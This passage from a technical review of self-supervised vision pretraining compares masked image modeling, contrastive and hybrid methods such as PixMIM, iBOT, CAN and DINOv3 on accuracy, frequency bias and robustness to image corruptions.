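2. A filter keeps the waves with a frequency of at most $r$ and deletes the others.
3. The inverse transform turns the remaining waves back into pixels, and the network predicts the hidden patches of this smoothed image.

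With $u$ and $v$ as the number of cycles across and down the image, the filter multiplies each wave by

$$M(u,v)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The encoder receives unfiltered patches, so the filter changes only the reconstruction target. The best radius was 40 cycles per image. For an idealised photograph whose power falls with the square of frequency, this filter removes 90% of the frequency components but only about 22% of the variance. The shortest remaining wavelength is 5.6 pixels, so the target loses fine fur and grain but keeps coarser texture. After this training, the network reconstructed high frequencies less accurately than MAE and low frequencies slightly more accurately.

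*PixMIM* also uses a larger crop. MAE normally trains on random crops of varying size, and after the mask removes three quarters of the patches, the visible ones cover only 17.1% of the object on average. The larger crop raises this to 22.1%, close to the maximum of 25%. The next table shows the effect of each change on a ViT-Base pretrained for 300 epochs. Segmentation means assigning a class to every pixel, and higher scores are better.

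| Version of MAE | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.8% | 61.5% | 43.9 |
| Smoothed target | 82.8% | 62.7% | 45.3 |
| Larger crop | 82.9% | 62.5% | 44.3 |
| Both | 83.2% | 63.3% | 46.2 |

Under linear probing, the crop helps almost as much as the filter, although it has nothing to do with the frequencies in the target.

The robustness tests used networks with both changes, so they don't separate the two effects. *PixMIM* raised shape bias in all three masked methods it was applied to: MAE, ConvMAE (a version with convolutions) and LSMAE (which works on longer sequences of patches). The paper shows the increases in a chart without exact values. Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell by 1.8 points for MAE, 0.8 for LSMAE and 0.2 for ConvMAE. The filter may be responsible, but a network that trains on more complete objects might also learn more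 about their shapes.

Even the largest of these gains, 1.8 points, is modest. It would close a third of the gap in the MultiMAE comparison, where MAE's corruption error was 5.4 points higher than MoCo v3's.

### Supplying detail from the early layers

In *Improving Pixel-based MIM by Reducing Wasted Modeling Capability*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept MAE's sharp target and changed where the decoder gets its detail. They first gave the decoder a weighted average of the outputs of all encoder layers, with learned weights. During training, the weights shifted towards the early layers.

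They repeated this with a supervised ViT and with EVA, which predicts CLIP's features for hidden patches. In both, the last layer had by far the largest weight. Since EVA also masks patches, the need for low-level detail seems to come from the pixel target rather than from masking. This agrees with Huang, Dong and colleagues, who found that MAE is more sensitive to high frequencies than BEiT.

In the final method, the decoder receives

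$$O=w_{12}\,x_{12}+\sum_{i\in W}w_i\,P_i(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $P_i$ is a learned linear map and the weights add up to one. The set $W$ contains five earlier layers, including the first. The last layer no longer has to carry all the detail that the decoder needs, and its token map did end up with weaker high frequencies and stronger low ones.

The method, called feature fusion, also works when combined with *PixMIM*. The next table compares fine-tuned ViT-Base networks on ImageNet-C and three other test sets. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The ImageNet-C column gives corruption error, where lower is better, and the other columns give accuracy.

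| Network | Clean | Corruption error | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 83.3% | 51.7 | 35.9% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| *PixMIM* | 83.5% | 49.9 | 37.1% | 49.6% | 35.9% |
| MAE with fusion | 83.6% | 49.0 | 37.2% | 51.0% | 36.8% |
| *PixMIM* with fusion | 83.6% | 48.5 | 40.1% | 51.6% | 37.8% |

Fusion reduces corruption error more than *PixMIM* does, even though the network still has to predict every fine detail. MAE's weakness may therefore depend less on the detail in its target than on having to carry that detail through to the last layer. But fusion also speeds up training. After 300 epochs, Liu and colleagues matched the segmentation results MAE reached after 1,600, so some of the gain in robustness could come from better features.

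### Hiding frequencies instead of patches

*Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* removes frequencies from the input and trains the network to restore them. For each image, the program deletes either all waves above 16 cycles per image or all waves below, with equal probability. The ViT processes every patch of the filtered image, and a single linear layer turns its output into a predicted image. The loss compares the Fourier transform of the prediction, $\hat F$, with that of the original, $F$, over the set $\Omega$ of deleted frequencies:

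$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega}\big|\hat F(u,v)-F(u,v)\big|$$

Predicting high frequencies (fine detail) from low ones (coarse content) gave 82.4% accuracy after fine-tuning, and the reverse gave 82.3%. Mixing the two tasks gave 83.1%. High frequencies are therefore no worse a target than low ones, at least for accuracy on clean images.

The study also pretrained networks on three standard image-restoration tasks: super-resolution, blur removal and noise removal. In super-resolution, the network learns to recover an image that has been shrunk to an eighth of its width and enlarged again. The shrunken image is 28 pixels wide and can hold at most 14 cycles across its width, so the network has to supply nearly all of the fine detail. For the masked-patch row, the ViT used MAE and the ResNet-50 used SimMIM.

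| Pretraining task | ViT-Base, clean | ViT-Base, corruption error | ResNet-50, corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 81.8% | 48.5 | 77.0 |
| Masked patches | 82.9% | 52.3 | 77.0 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4% | 46.3 | 73.6 |
| Removing blur | 81.7% | 49.2 | 74.8 |
| Removing noise | 82.7% | 47.8 | 78.0 |
| Masked frequencies | 83.1% | 47.5 | 74.2 |

Super-resolution produces the best score with both architectures, six points better than MAE with the ViT. It would be expected to have one of the worst scores if predicting fine detail made networks fragile. One likely reason for the result is that the network receives only coarse content during pretraining and has to learn as much as it can from low frequencies, whereas MAE always receives sharp patches. The frequencies in the input may thus matter more for robustness than those in the target.

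The comparison has two weaknesses. Super-resolution hides no patches, so it differs from MAE in more than frequency. Its training images also resemble the blurred and pixelated images in ImageNet-C, which could account for much of its lead. A cleaner test would evaluate the two halves of Masked Frequency Modeling separately on each type of corruption, because they differ only in which frequencies the network receives and which it predicts.

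### Training DINOv2 on low frequencies first

*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps DINOv2's loss but changes its training images. For the first 75% of training, it shrinks every crop to half its width, from 224 to 112 pixels for large crops and from 96 to 48 for small ones. This halves the highest frequency a large crop can hold, from 112 cycles to 56. For the last 25%, it uses full-size crops and adds Gaussian noise to one randomly placed square in each image.

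The patches stay 16 pixels wide, so a shrunken large crop has 49 patches instead of 196. If computation is proportional to the number of patches, running three quarters of the training with a quarter of the patches and the rest with all of them takes 44% of the usual computation. This is close to the 2.25-fold saving that Zhang and colleagues report.

With a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, pretraining time fell from 16.6 to 10.3 days, a factor of 1.6. Some of this saving may come from a shorter schedule, because the paper gives the length of the baseline run as 200 epochs in one place and 250 in another. The method did not make the network more robust at this scale. Its error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, against 56.5% for ordinary DINOv2, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%.

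Smaller experiments with a ViT-Small and 100 ImageNet classes separate the effects of the two changes. The next table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the published results averaged by group. The test includes four corruptions beyond the usual 15.

| Corruptions | Low frequencies first | Noise squares | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, fog, frost | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
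| Five kinds of blur, snow | −0.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Four kinds of noise | −1.9 | +24.5 | +24.5 |
| Elastic distortion, JPEG, pixelation, saturation, spatter | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| All 19 | −0.2 | +5.6 | +6.0 |
| Clean images | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Early training on coarse images seems to have made the network rely more on high frequencies. With the low-frequency stage alone, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on reduced contrast but fell by about two points on noise, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-50 with a high-pass filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reliance to the final stage, in which the network has to learn high frequencies late.

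Most of these differences are only one or two points, and motion blur changed in the opposite direction, with a gain of 2.2. But clean accuracy was nearly the same, so the changes don't simply reflect a better or worse network. They suggest that a network's final bias can't be inferred from the images that made up most of its training.

The noise squares have a much larger effect, but that effect is also easier to explain, because the network trains on Gaussian noise and then does well on Gaussian noise and three similar corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the test corruptions for this reason. Noise accounts for about 85% of the total gain from the combined method, so the gain is weak evidence of a general preference for low frequencies.

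The combined method also worked with a purely contrastive loss. A ResNet trained with SimCLR improved from 31.0% to 38.7% accuracy on corrupted images, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 64.5%. Because the loss was the same in both cases, gaps of almost eight points between other models may not be due to their losses.

### Learning from noisy images

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining when every available image is noisy in *Ditch the Denoiser*. They first train a separate network to remove noise, without clean examples. They then train DINOv2 on the cleaned images and afterwards on the noisy originals, when the denoiser is no longer needed. A stronger version keeps a frozen copy of the teacher from training on the cleaned images. While training on the noisy images, the student learns to match both its ordinary teacher and the frozen teacher's output for the cleaned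 version of the same image.

They tested this on ImageNet with a ViT-Base, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 255, the full range of pixel values. Training and testing on noisy images gave 51.0% accuracy under linear probing, compared with 79.0% for clean images. The curriculum raised accuracy on noisy images to 53.5%, and the frozen teacher raised it to 55.8%.

The benefit depended strongly on the pretraining method. With weaker noise and 100 classes, the results for networks of the same size, ViT-Small, were:

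| Method | Noisy images only | Cleaned images first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 52.2% | 55.3% | 3.1 |
| DINO | 57.9% | 62.1% | 4.2 |
| DINOv2 | 55.4% | 68.1% | 12.7 |

DINO is better than DINOv2 when both train only on noisy images, but DINOv2 is better when both start with cleaned ones. A ranking of objectives on noisy data can therefore depend on the order of the images. It can also depend on the length of training, since the advantage of starting DINOv2 with cleaned images shrank from 12.7 points after 200 epochs to 2.0 after 1,000. These tests did not include MAE or SimMIM, so they don't show whether masked networks would benefit as much.

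### A training schedule modelled on infant vision

Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained mostly supervised networks on images that imitate how human sight develops. Early images are blurred, weakly coloured and missing low-contrast content, and these limits ease during training. In a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images, shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.70 and accuracy increased by two points. A stricter schedule raised shape bias to 0.90 but reduced accuracy somewhat. SimCLR and BYOL networks also became more shape-biased with this training.

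Blur contributed surprisingly little. In a version with a shape bias of 0.85, the contrast restriction alone gave 0.73 and blur alone gave 0.41, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training. The contrast restriction removes frequency components of the image whose strength falls below a threshold. Strong contrasts tend to lie along the outlines of objects, which may be why removing weak components has more effect than removing high frequencies in general.

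### Augmentation as a rival explanation

Unlike MAE, standard MoCo v3 and DINO networks train on blurred and recoloured views. This trains them to ignore fine detail and changes in brightness and contrast, which could explain some of their robustness, regardless of any effect of the loss.

Van Assel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to test how much the choice of augmentation matters. Their theory predicts that joint embedding discards irrelevant variation only if the augmentations contain enough of it. To create such variation, they applied one corruption at a fixed strength to the training and test images. They then added the same type of corruption to the augmentations at strength 1 or 2, or left it out. They tested SimCLR with 16 corruptions at five strengths each, for 80 settings in total. For four of the corruptions, they also tested BYOL and VICReg, a joint-embedding method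 that prevents collapse by keeping its outputs varied and uncorrelated.

| Method | Settings | Matching noise helped | Helped on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80 | 67.5% | 68.75% |
| BYOL | 20 | 60% | 85% |
| VICReg | 20 | 85% | 85% |

The percentages for SimCLR are less impressive than they look. If a setting counts as improved when either of the two added strengths beats adding none, chance would produce an improvement in two thirds of the settings. The largest gains are better evidence. Matching augmentation raised VICReg's accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9% in the most severe fog, and SimCLR's from 49.0% to 67.1% in slightly weaker fog. Each figure is an average over five runs, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

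Matching noise did not help SimCLR with brightness changes or spatter, and for several corruptions it helped only at some strengths. Spatter can cover the object itself, which breaks the theory's assumption that the noise and the useful features are separate.

Van Assel and colleagues kept the augmentations the same and changed the objective, training SimCLR and a supervised network on corrupted images. SimCLR's accuracy fell much faster as the corruption grew stronger. For fog and frost, it could drop from about 80% to 40%, while the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable. A supervised network can learn from its labels to ignore a corruption that the augmentations do not cover, but SimCLR can learn this only from the augmentations. The choice of augmentations is therefore especially important for joint-embedding methods.

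These experiments show that augmentation can have a large effect when the loss is fixed. But all of the networks trained on corrupted images, so the experiments don't measure how much the blur in MoCo v3's recipe helps a network trained on clean photographs and later tested on blurred ones.

### How much the objective explains

Augmentation probably doesn't explain all the differences between methods. Van Assel and colleagues compared MAE, DINO and BYOL on corrupted ImageNet images, using each method's default augmentations. Training on blurred views may therefore have given DINO and BYOL an advantage on zoom blur and pixelation. In the Gaussian-noise test, all three networks trained on noisy images, but none of their augmentations added noise. Between the mildest and strongest noise, MAE still lost roughly twice as large a share of its accuracy as DINO and BYOL. This suggests that the objective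 also contributes, although blurring averages out noise and might have helped DINO and BYOL here too.

DINO and MoCo v3 use nearly the same colour changes and blur, but they differ in shape bias. Among the ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, MoCo v3 was more shape-biased than the supervised network, and DINO was slightly less shape-biased than it. Blurred and recoloured views are therefore not enough to produce a preference for shape. The difference may come from the loss or from DINO's small crops, which often contain only part of an object.

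The evidence that the objective matters is strongest for attention. Huang and colleagues mathematically derive attention collapse from a contrastive loss without colour changes or blur, and collapse also occurs in supervised networks. The pixel target seems to contribute to sensitivity to high frequencies, since networks that predict codes or features behave differently from MAE even though they also mask patches. Augmentation is at least as plausible an explanation as the loss for differences in how networks respond to blur, brightness and contrast. None of these experiments shows how much of the difference between the two families is due to the objective, and changing only the images has produced effects larger than the usual gaps between them.

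A fair test would pretrain MoCo v3 and MAE with each set of augmentations and measure shape bias and accuracy on each corruption for all four networks. Blur could be added to MAE in two ways. Blurring the whole image before setting the target would train MAE to predict blurred patches, much as in *PixMIM*. Blurring only the visible patches would also train it to remove blur, which changes the objective as well as the augmentation. The experiment would need both versions to tell these two effects apart.

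## Training with both objectives

Hybrid methods train one encoder with both contrastive learning and masked image modeling, usually so that its image summary separates classes well and its patch tokens keep local detail. The two objectives work best with different inputs. Contrastive methods compare unmasked but strongly augmented views, while masked methods hide much of a lightly augmented image. Hybrid methods differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch and in what they predict for the hidden patches.

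### A weighted sum of losses

The simplest hybrid adds one loss to the other. Park and colleagues combined SimMIM's loss with MoCo v3's:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIM}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

With λ at 0 this is SimMIM, and with λ at 1 it is MoCo v3. In a hybrid of this kind, the encoder processes masked images for the first loss and pairs of augmented views for the second, and each loss has its own small head on top of the encoder. Gradient descent then updates the shared weights with

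$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIM}}+\lambda\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, one update improves both tasks. If they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel.

On ImageNet, the hybrid could beat both original methods under linear probing and after fine-tuning. Park and colleagues also tested a version with λ = 0.2 on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species, and on ADE20K, a segmentation dataset:

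| Pretraining | iNaturalist 2018, accuracy | ADE20K, segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM (λ = 0) | 62.1% | 35.4 |
| Hybrid (λ = 0.2) | 68.8% | 42.2 |
| MoCo v3 (λ = 1) | 66.2% | 39.7 |

The hybrid leads MoCo v3 by about 2.5 points on both tasks and SimMIM by almost 7. MoCo v3 beats SimMIM at segmentation here, although Park and colleagues argue that masked networks are better at dense prediction. The hybrid was pretrained for only 100 epochs, so a longer schedule might change the ranking.

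The hybrid's early layers resemble those of a masked network. Their attention depends on the patch, and they strengthen high token-map frequencies. The late layers resemble those of a contrastive network, with nearly uniform attention maps and weaker high frequencies. Park and colleagues did not test the hybrid on corrupted images, so it could combine both kinds of processing and still be as sensitive to noise as SimMIM.

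### Contrastive learning on masked views

CAN, from Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *A simple, efficient and scalable contrastive masked autoencoder for learning visual representations*, applies both losses to the same masked images. The program makes two views of an image with SimCLR's augmentations, adds a little Gaussian noise to each and hides half of the patches. The encoder processes only the visible half. Its output then goes to three tasks:

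- InfoNCE compares the averaged tokens of the two views.
- A small decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden patches.
- The same decoder predicts the noise that the program added to the visible patches.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAN}}=\lambda_{C}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda_{R}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{N}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}},\qquad \lambda_C+\lambda_R+\lambda_N=1$$

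The best contrastive weight was only 0.03, but the contrastive loss was much larger than the reconstruction loss. At the end of training they were 9.143 and 0.1633, so a weight of 0.03 makes their contributions similar in size. The small weight therefore isn't evidence that the contrastive loss hardly matters, and it shouldn't be compared with the 0.2 in Park and colleagues' hybrid.

With the same masking, joint training also reached a slightly lower value of each loss than training on that loss alone. The contrastive loss was 9.143 instead of 9.157, and the reconstruction loss was 0.1633 instead of 0.1658. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the objectives are complementary. The differences are only about 0.2% and 1.5%, so they are better evidence that the objectives don't seriously conflict than that they help each other much.

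The two objectives conflict over how much to mask. SimCLR's accuracy fell with more masked patches, whereas reconstruction becomes trivial with too few. CAN worked best with less masking than MAE's 75%.

Mishra and colleagues added the noise-prediction task because they expected the model to learn mostly low frequencies from reconstruction and high frequencies from predicting noise. Their expectation about reconstruction is the opposite of how Park and colleagues describe masked image modeling, but it agrees with the argument that models trained by reconstruction learn high-variance components first. In an ablation, accuracy was 67.9% without noise, 68.6% with noise added to the input, and 68.9% when the model also had to predict the noise, so most of the gain came from using noise as an augmentation.

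*Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduces CMAE, which gives its two branches different inputs. The main encoder processes the visible patches of an image without colour changes, as in MAE. One decoder predicts the hidden pixels, and another predicts features for the complete image, which are averaged into a single vector. A second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first's, processes a complete view with altered colours. The contrastive loss compares this encoder's averaged output with the vector from the feature decoder. Reconstruction and contrastive learning each keep the augmentations that suit them, and the feature decoder fills in missing content before the comparison.

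CMAE was less accurate when its two views were independent random crops, which contrastive methods usually use. If two crops share half their area and the mask leaves 49 of the first crop's 196 patches visible, only about 25 of those visible patches show anything that also appears in the second crop. The loss may then train the model to match unrelated content. Huang, Jin and colleagues instead cut both views from one slightly larger crop, with a small shift between them.

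### Predicting a teacher's patch features

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, replaced pixels with a target that the network learns during training. Their method, iBOT, extends DINO's student and teacher with a loss on individual patches. One update works as follows:

1. The program makes two augmented views, $u$ and $v$, and hides blocks of patches in each to produce $\hat u$ and $\hat v$.
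2. The teacher processes the complete views, and the student processes the masked ones, with a learned placeholder at each hidden position.
3. A head turns each network's class token and patch tokens into probabilities over 8,192 unnamed categories.
4. The class loss compares the class tokens of different views. The patch loss compares the student's and teacher's tokens at the same hidden position of the same view.

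For one direction of the comparison, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}=-\sum_{k}P_t^{\text{class}}(v)_k\,\log P_s^{\text{class}}(\hat u)_k$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}=-\sum_{i}m_i\sum_{k}P_t^{\text{patch}}(u)_{i,k}\,\log P_s^{\text{patch}}(\hat u)_{i,k}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is hidden and 0 otherwise, $k$ runs over the categories, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The program repeats the calculation with the views swapped, averages the results and adds the two losses with equal weight. It then updates the student and teacher as in DINO.

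For a hidden patch of fur, the patch loss only requires the student to match the teacher's categories, not to reproduce the exact position of each stripe. Zhou and colleagues found that some of these categories group patches by object part, such as headlights or dogs' ears, and others by texture, such as striped or curly surfaces. The target therefore contains information about both object parts and texture.

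iBOT's training became unstable when it combined masking with DINO's small crops, probably because the student received masked large crops together with complete small ones. Zhou and colleagues solved this by leaving half of the images unmasked and hiding 10% to 50% of the patches in the rest.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 use the same two losses and a third term that spreads the features of different images apart. *DINOv3* gives the total for the main training stage as

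$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}$$

Each loss has a separate head, so the network can process its features differently for the two tasks.

A hybrid can also keep the pixel target and add feature prediction. Wu, Mo and colleagues, in *Masked Momentum Contrastive Learning for Zero-shot Semantic Understanding*, sum a pixel loss and contrastive losses on the patches and the class token, all with equal weight. They found that pixel reconstruction alone makes patches similar both within an object and across different objects. They include the patch-level contrastive loss to separate the objects.

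### Separate objectives for early and late layers

In the methods described so far, every loss can change every layer of the encoder. Layer Grafted Pre-training instead assigns masked image modeling to the early layers and contrastive learning to the late ones. If the contrastive gradient stops at the boundary, the two losses cannot change the same weights in opposite directions. However, the late layers can then use only the information that the early layers have kept.

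Park and colleagues propose the same division as a direction for future research, which fits their finding that SimMIM's early layers and MoCo v3's late layers matter most. But their weighted-sum hybrid developed a similar division without any such restriction, so it is unclear how much a strict separation would add.

### Accuracy

Combining the objectives usually improves classification, though the gains after fine-tuning are small. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two hybrids and the methods they build on:

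| Network and pretraining data | Method | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | SimCLR | 73.9% | 83.4% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | MAE | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | CAN | 76.2% | 84.7% |
| ViT-Large, 300 million web images | SimCLR | 73.4% | 85.5% |
| ViT-Large, 300 million web images | MAE | 64.1% | 85.4% |
| ViT-Large, 300 million web images | CAN | 75.4% | 86.1% |
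| ViT-Base, ImageNet | DINO | 78.2% | 83.6% |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | iBOT | 79.5% | 84.0% |

The MAE results come from Mishra and colleagues' own implementation. MAE's developers reached 84.9% after fine-tuning with the same network size and data, slightly above CAN. With ViT-Base, CAN and the published MAE both score 83.6% with fine-tuning after 1,600 epochs. CAN's linear-probe accuracy (74.8%) is higher than MAE's (68.0%) but lower than that of MoCo v3 (76.7%) and DINO. CAN's clearest advantage is therefore over MAE in linear probing.

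CMAE reports a larger gain after fine-tuning, from MAE's 83.6% to 84.7%. Huang, Jin and colleagues argue that simpler combinations had brought only marginal improvements because of mismatched inputs and features.

An unsuitable target can make a hybrid worse than its contrastive part. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a ViT-Small, 300 epochs of pretraining and no small crops:

| Losses | Nearest neighbours | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
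|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss only (DINO) | 67.9% | 72.5% | 80.6% |
| Patch loss only | 9.5% | 29.8% | 79.4% |
| Both (iBOT) | 69.1% | 74.2% | 81.5% |
| BEiT's codes only | 6.9% | 23.5% | 81.4% |
| BEiT's codes and DINO's class loss | 48.0% | 62.7% | 81.2% |

Adding iBOT's patch loss to DINO raises linear-probe accuracy by 1.7 points, while adding BEiT's loss lowers it by 9.8. BEiT's codes come from a fixed network and mostly describe low-level detail, so predicting them may push the final layer toward different features than the class loss does. After fine-tuning, the two hybrids are only 0.3 points apart, so this conflict mostly affects how easily a linear classifier can use the features.

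In iBOT, the patch loss alone fails because the teacher does not yet provide useful targets early in training. The class loss trains the teacher's features to carry semantic information, and the patch loss extends that information to individual patches.

### Dense prediction

Patch-level feature prediction helps most on tasks that require naming the content of each region. Zhou and colleagues compared ViT-Base networks on object detection with COCO and on segmentation with ADE20K, where higher scores are better:

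| Pretraining | Detection | Segmentation, fine-tuned | Segmentation, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 50.1 | 45.8 | 27.4 |
| DINO | 50.1 | 46.8 | 34.5 |
| iBOT | 51.2 | 50.0 | 38.3 |

Another test shows that iBOT's patch tokens contain more class information than DINO's. A linear classifier that used only the patch receiving the most attention in a ViT-Small was 17.9 points more accurate with iBOT's features than with DINO's. The difference was 0.9 points when the classifier used the standard summary of the whole image.

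The advantage did not extend to every task that uses patches. iBOT and DINO both scored 61.8 on tracking objects through a video. Tracking requires a network to tell one dog from another, and a token that mainly records "dog" helps little with that.

In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this difference by training ViTs of four sizes on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with and without iBOT's patch loss and masking. They kept all other settings the same within each size. The patch loss improved classification, segmentation and detection at every size, but its effect on local information depended on network size.

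They measured local information in two ways. To test patch matching, they cut out a region covering a tenth of an image, enlarged it and checked whether each of its patches was most similar to a patch from the correct region of the original. To test appearance information, they trained a linear map to predict colours, edge directions, texture statistics and frequency content from the patch tokens.

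| Network | Change in patch matching, last layer | Video tracking | Appearance, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | −11.8 points | Worse | Little change overall |
| ViT-Base | −16.9 points | Worse | Little change overall |
| ViT-Large | +3.3 points | Slightly better | Harder to recover |
| ViT-Huge | +4.0 points | Slightly better | Harder to recover |

In the two larger networks, adding a masked loss made texture harder to read from the last layer, so masked training doesn't always strengthen texture. This is probably because iBOT predicts learned features and can discard surface detail that a pixel target would require. MAE and SimMIM predict pixels, and colour and coarse pixel content stayed easy to recover from their deep layers. A hybrid with a feature target therefore shouldn't be expected to have SimMIM's texture bias.

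### The decline of patch features in long training

Even with a patch loss, local features can deteriorate as training continues. *DINOv3* describes this in models larger than ViT-Large. ImageNet accuracy kept improving, but segmentation accuracy began to fall after about 200,000 updates. It eventually dropped below its early level in the 7-billion-parameter model. Patch tokens became more similar to the class token, and those from unrelated parts of an image became similar to each other.

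*DINOv3* introduces a remedy called Gram anchoring, which makes the similarities between patches stay close to those in an earlier version of the network. Let $X_S$ be a matrix with one row for each of the student's patch tokens, scaled to length one, and $X_G$ the same matrix for the earlier network. The additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

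The product $X_SX_S^{\top}$ is a Gram matrix that lists the similarity between every pair of patches. The Gram matrices in style transfer compare pairs of features instead. The subscript $F$ means the loss adds up the squared differences between all corresponding entries.

For example, two patches from a dog might have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a patch of the grass behind it in the earlier network. If only the similarities to the grass later rise, to 0.6, the loss is 4 × 0.5², or 1, because each of the two dog–grass pairs appears twice in the matrix. If the network instead rotated all three patches' feature vectors in the same way, their similarities would not change and the loss would be zero. The features can therefore keep developing as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

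The 7-billion-parameter model trained for a million updates before this loss was added. The reference network initially came from an early stage of training, and the current teacher replaced it every 10,000 updates. In a stronger version, the reference network processes images at twice the usual resolution, and its feature maps are then shrunk to the normal size, which smooths them.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K segmentation | Depth error |
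|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| With Gram anchoring | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| With high-resolution anchoring | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Segmentation improved by up to 5.4 points with almost no drop in classification performance. The improvement began within 10,000 updates, so the earlier training had not permanently destroyed the local structure. Other developers have adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, adds the loss for a final 20,000 updates, using a reference network from a point in training before its patch features began to decline.

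*DINOv3* attributes the decline to an unstable balance in which the image-level loss gradually dominates the patch loss. Its experiments don't isolate that cause, because both losses were active throughout. In the smaller ViT-Small and ViT-Base, however, Weng and colleagues found that patch matching generally held steady or improved under DINO's image-level class loss alone and often declined late in training when they added the patch loss. One possible reason is that a feature target rewards the network for treating all patches of a building alike, including its windows. The large DINOv3 models trained on about ten times as many image samples, so their decline may have a different cause.

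Gram anchoring can preserve only the relations present in its reference network. Weng and colleagues tested this by comparing a reference trained with both losses to one trained with DINO's loss alone. In ViT-Base, patch matching rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the two-loss reference and to 40.8% with the DINO reference, close to the roughly 41.7% that DINO reaches without the patch loss. In ViT-Large, the DINO reference made appearance easier to recover but reduced patch matching. Anchoring therefore helps segmentation but does not restore every kind of local information.

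### Robustness to corruptions

The best controlled evidence on corruptions comes from iBOT and DINO. Zhou and colleagues compared ViT-Small networks that both trained on ImageNet, using linear classifiers on frozen features:

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.0% | 51.7 |
| iBOT | 77.9% | 48.1 |

Because the score is relative to AlexNet's errors, a reduction of 3.6 corresponds to almost three points of accuracy on corrupted images, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. If errors on corrupted images had fallen only in proportion to errors on clean ones, the corruption error would be about 49.7. By this measure, better general accuracy can explain a little over half of the improvement.

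The remaining gain may come from the patch loss or from the masking. The student in iBOT has to produce the right class output from an incomplete image, so masking acts as a form of augmentation even without a patch loss. Zhou and colleagues also tuned the crop sizes for iBOT. Training a DINO network on masked views without a patch loss would separate the effects of the two.

The published result is only an average over the 15 corruptions, so the gain could come from noise, blur, contrast or any mixture of them. If any masked objective made a network depend on fragile fine detail, as a simple reading of the frequency hypothesis predicts, adding one to DINO should have raised the average error. The error fell, which counts against that prediction. This result fits the earlier finding that MAE is more sensitive to high frequencies than BEiT, which also masks patches but doesn't predict pixels.

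There is less relevant evidence on hybrids that predict pixels. Mishra and colleagues report that CAN beats SimCLR and MAE in nearly all of their robustness tests, but the test sets they name contain new photographs, unusual renditions and difficult examples rather than corrupted images. A good score for CAN on noisy images would also be hard to interpret, because CAN trains on them. Huang, Jin and colleagues support CMAE with results on classification, segmentation and detection, which do not measure robustness to corruption.

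The lowest corruption errors belong to much larger models. *DINOv3* compares frozen networks with linear classifiers:

| Model | Size | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | ViT-7B | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | ViT-G | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-g | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | ViT-7B | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| Franca | ViT-g | 84.8% | 40.0 |

These networks processed images as 1,024 patches, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the small iBOT and DINO networks. They also differ from one another in too many ways for a comparison to show what a second objective contributes. DINOv3 has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2, and its training used a much larger dataset, Gram anchoring and a final high-resolution stage.

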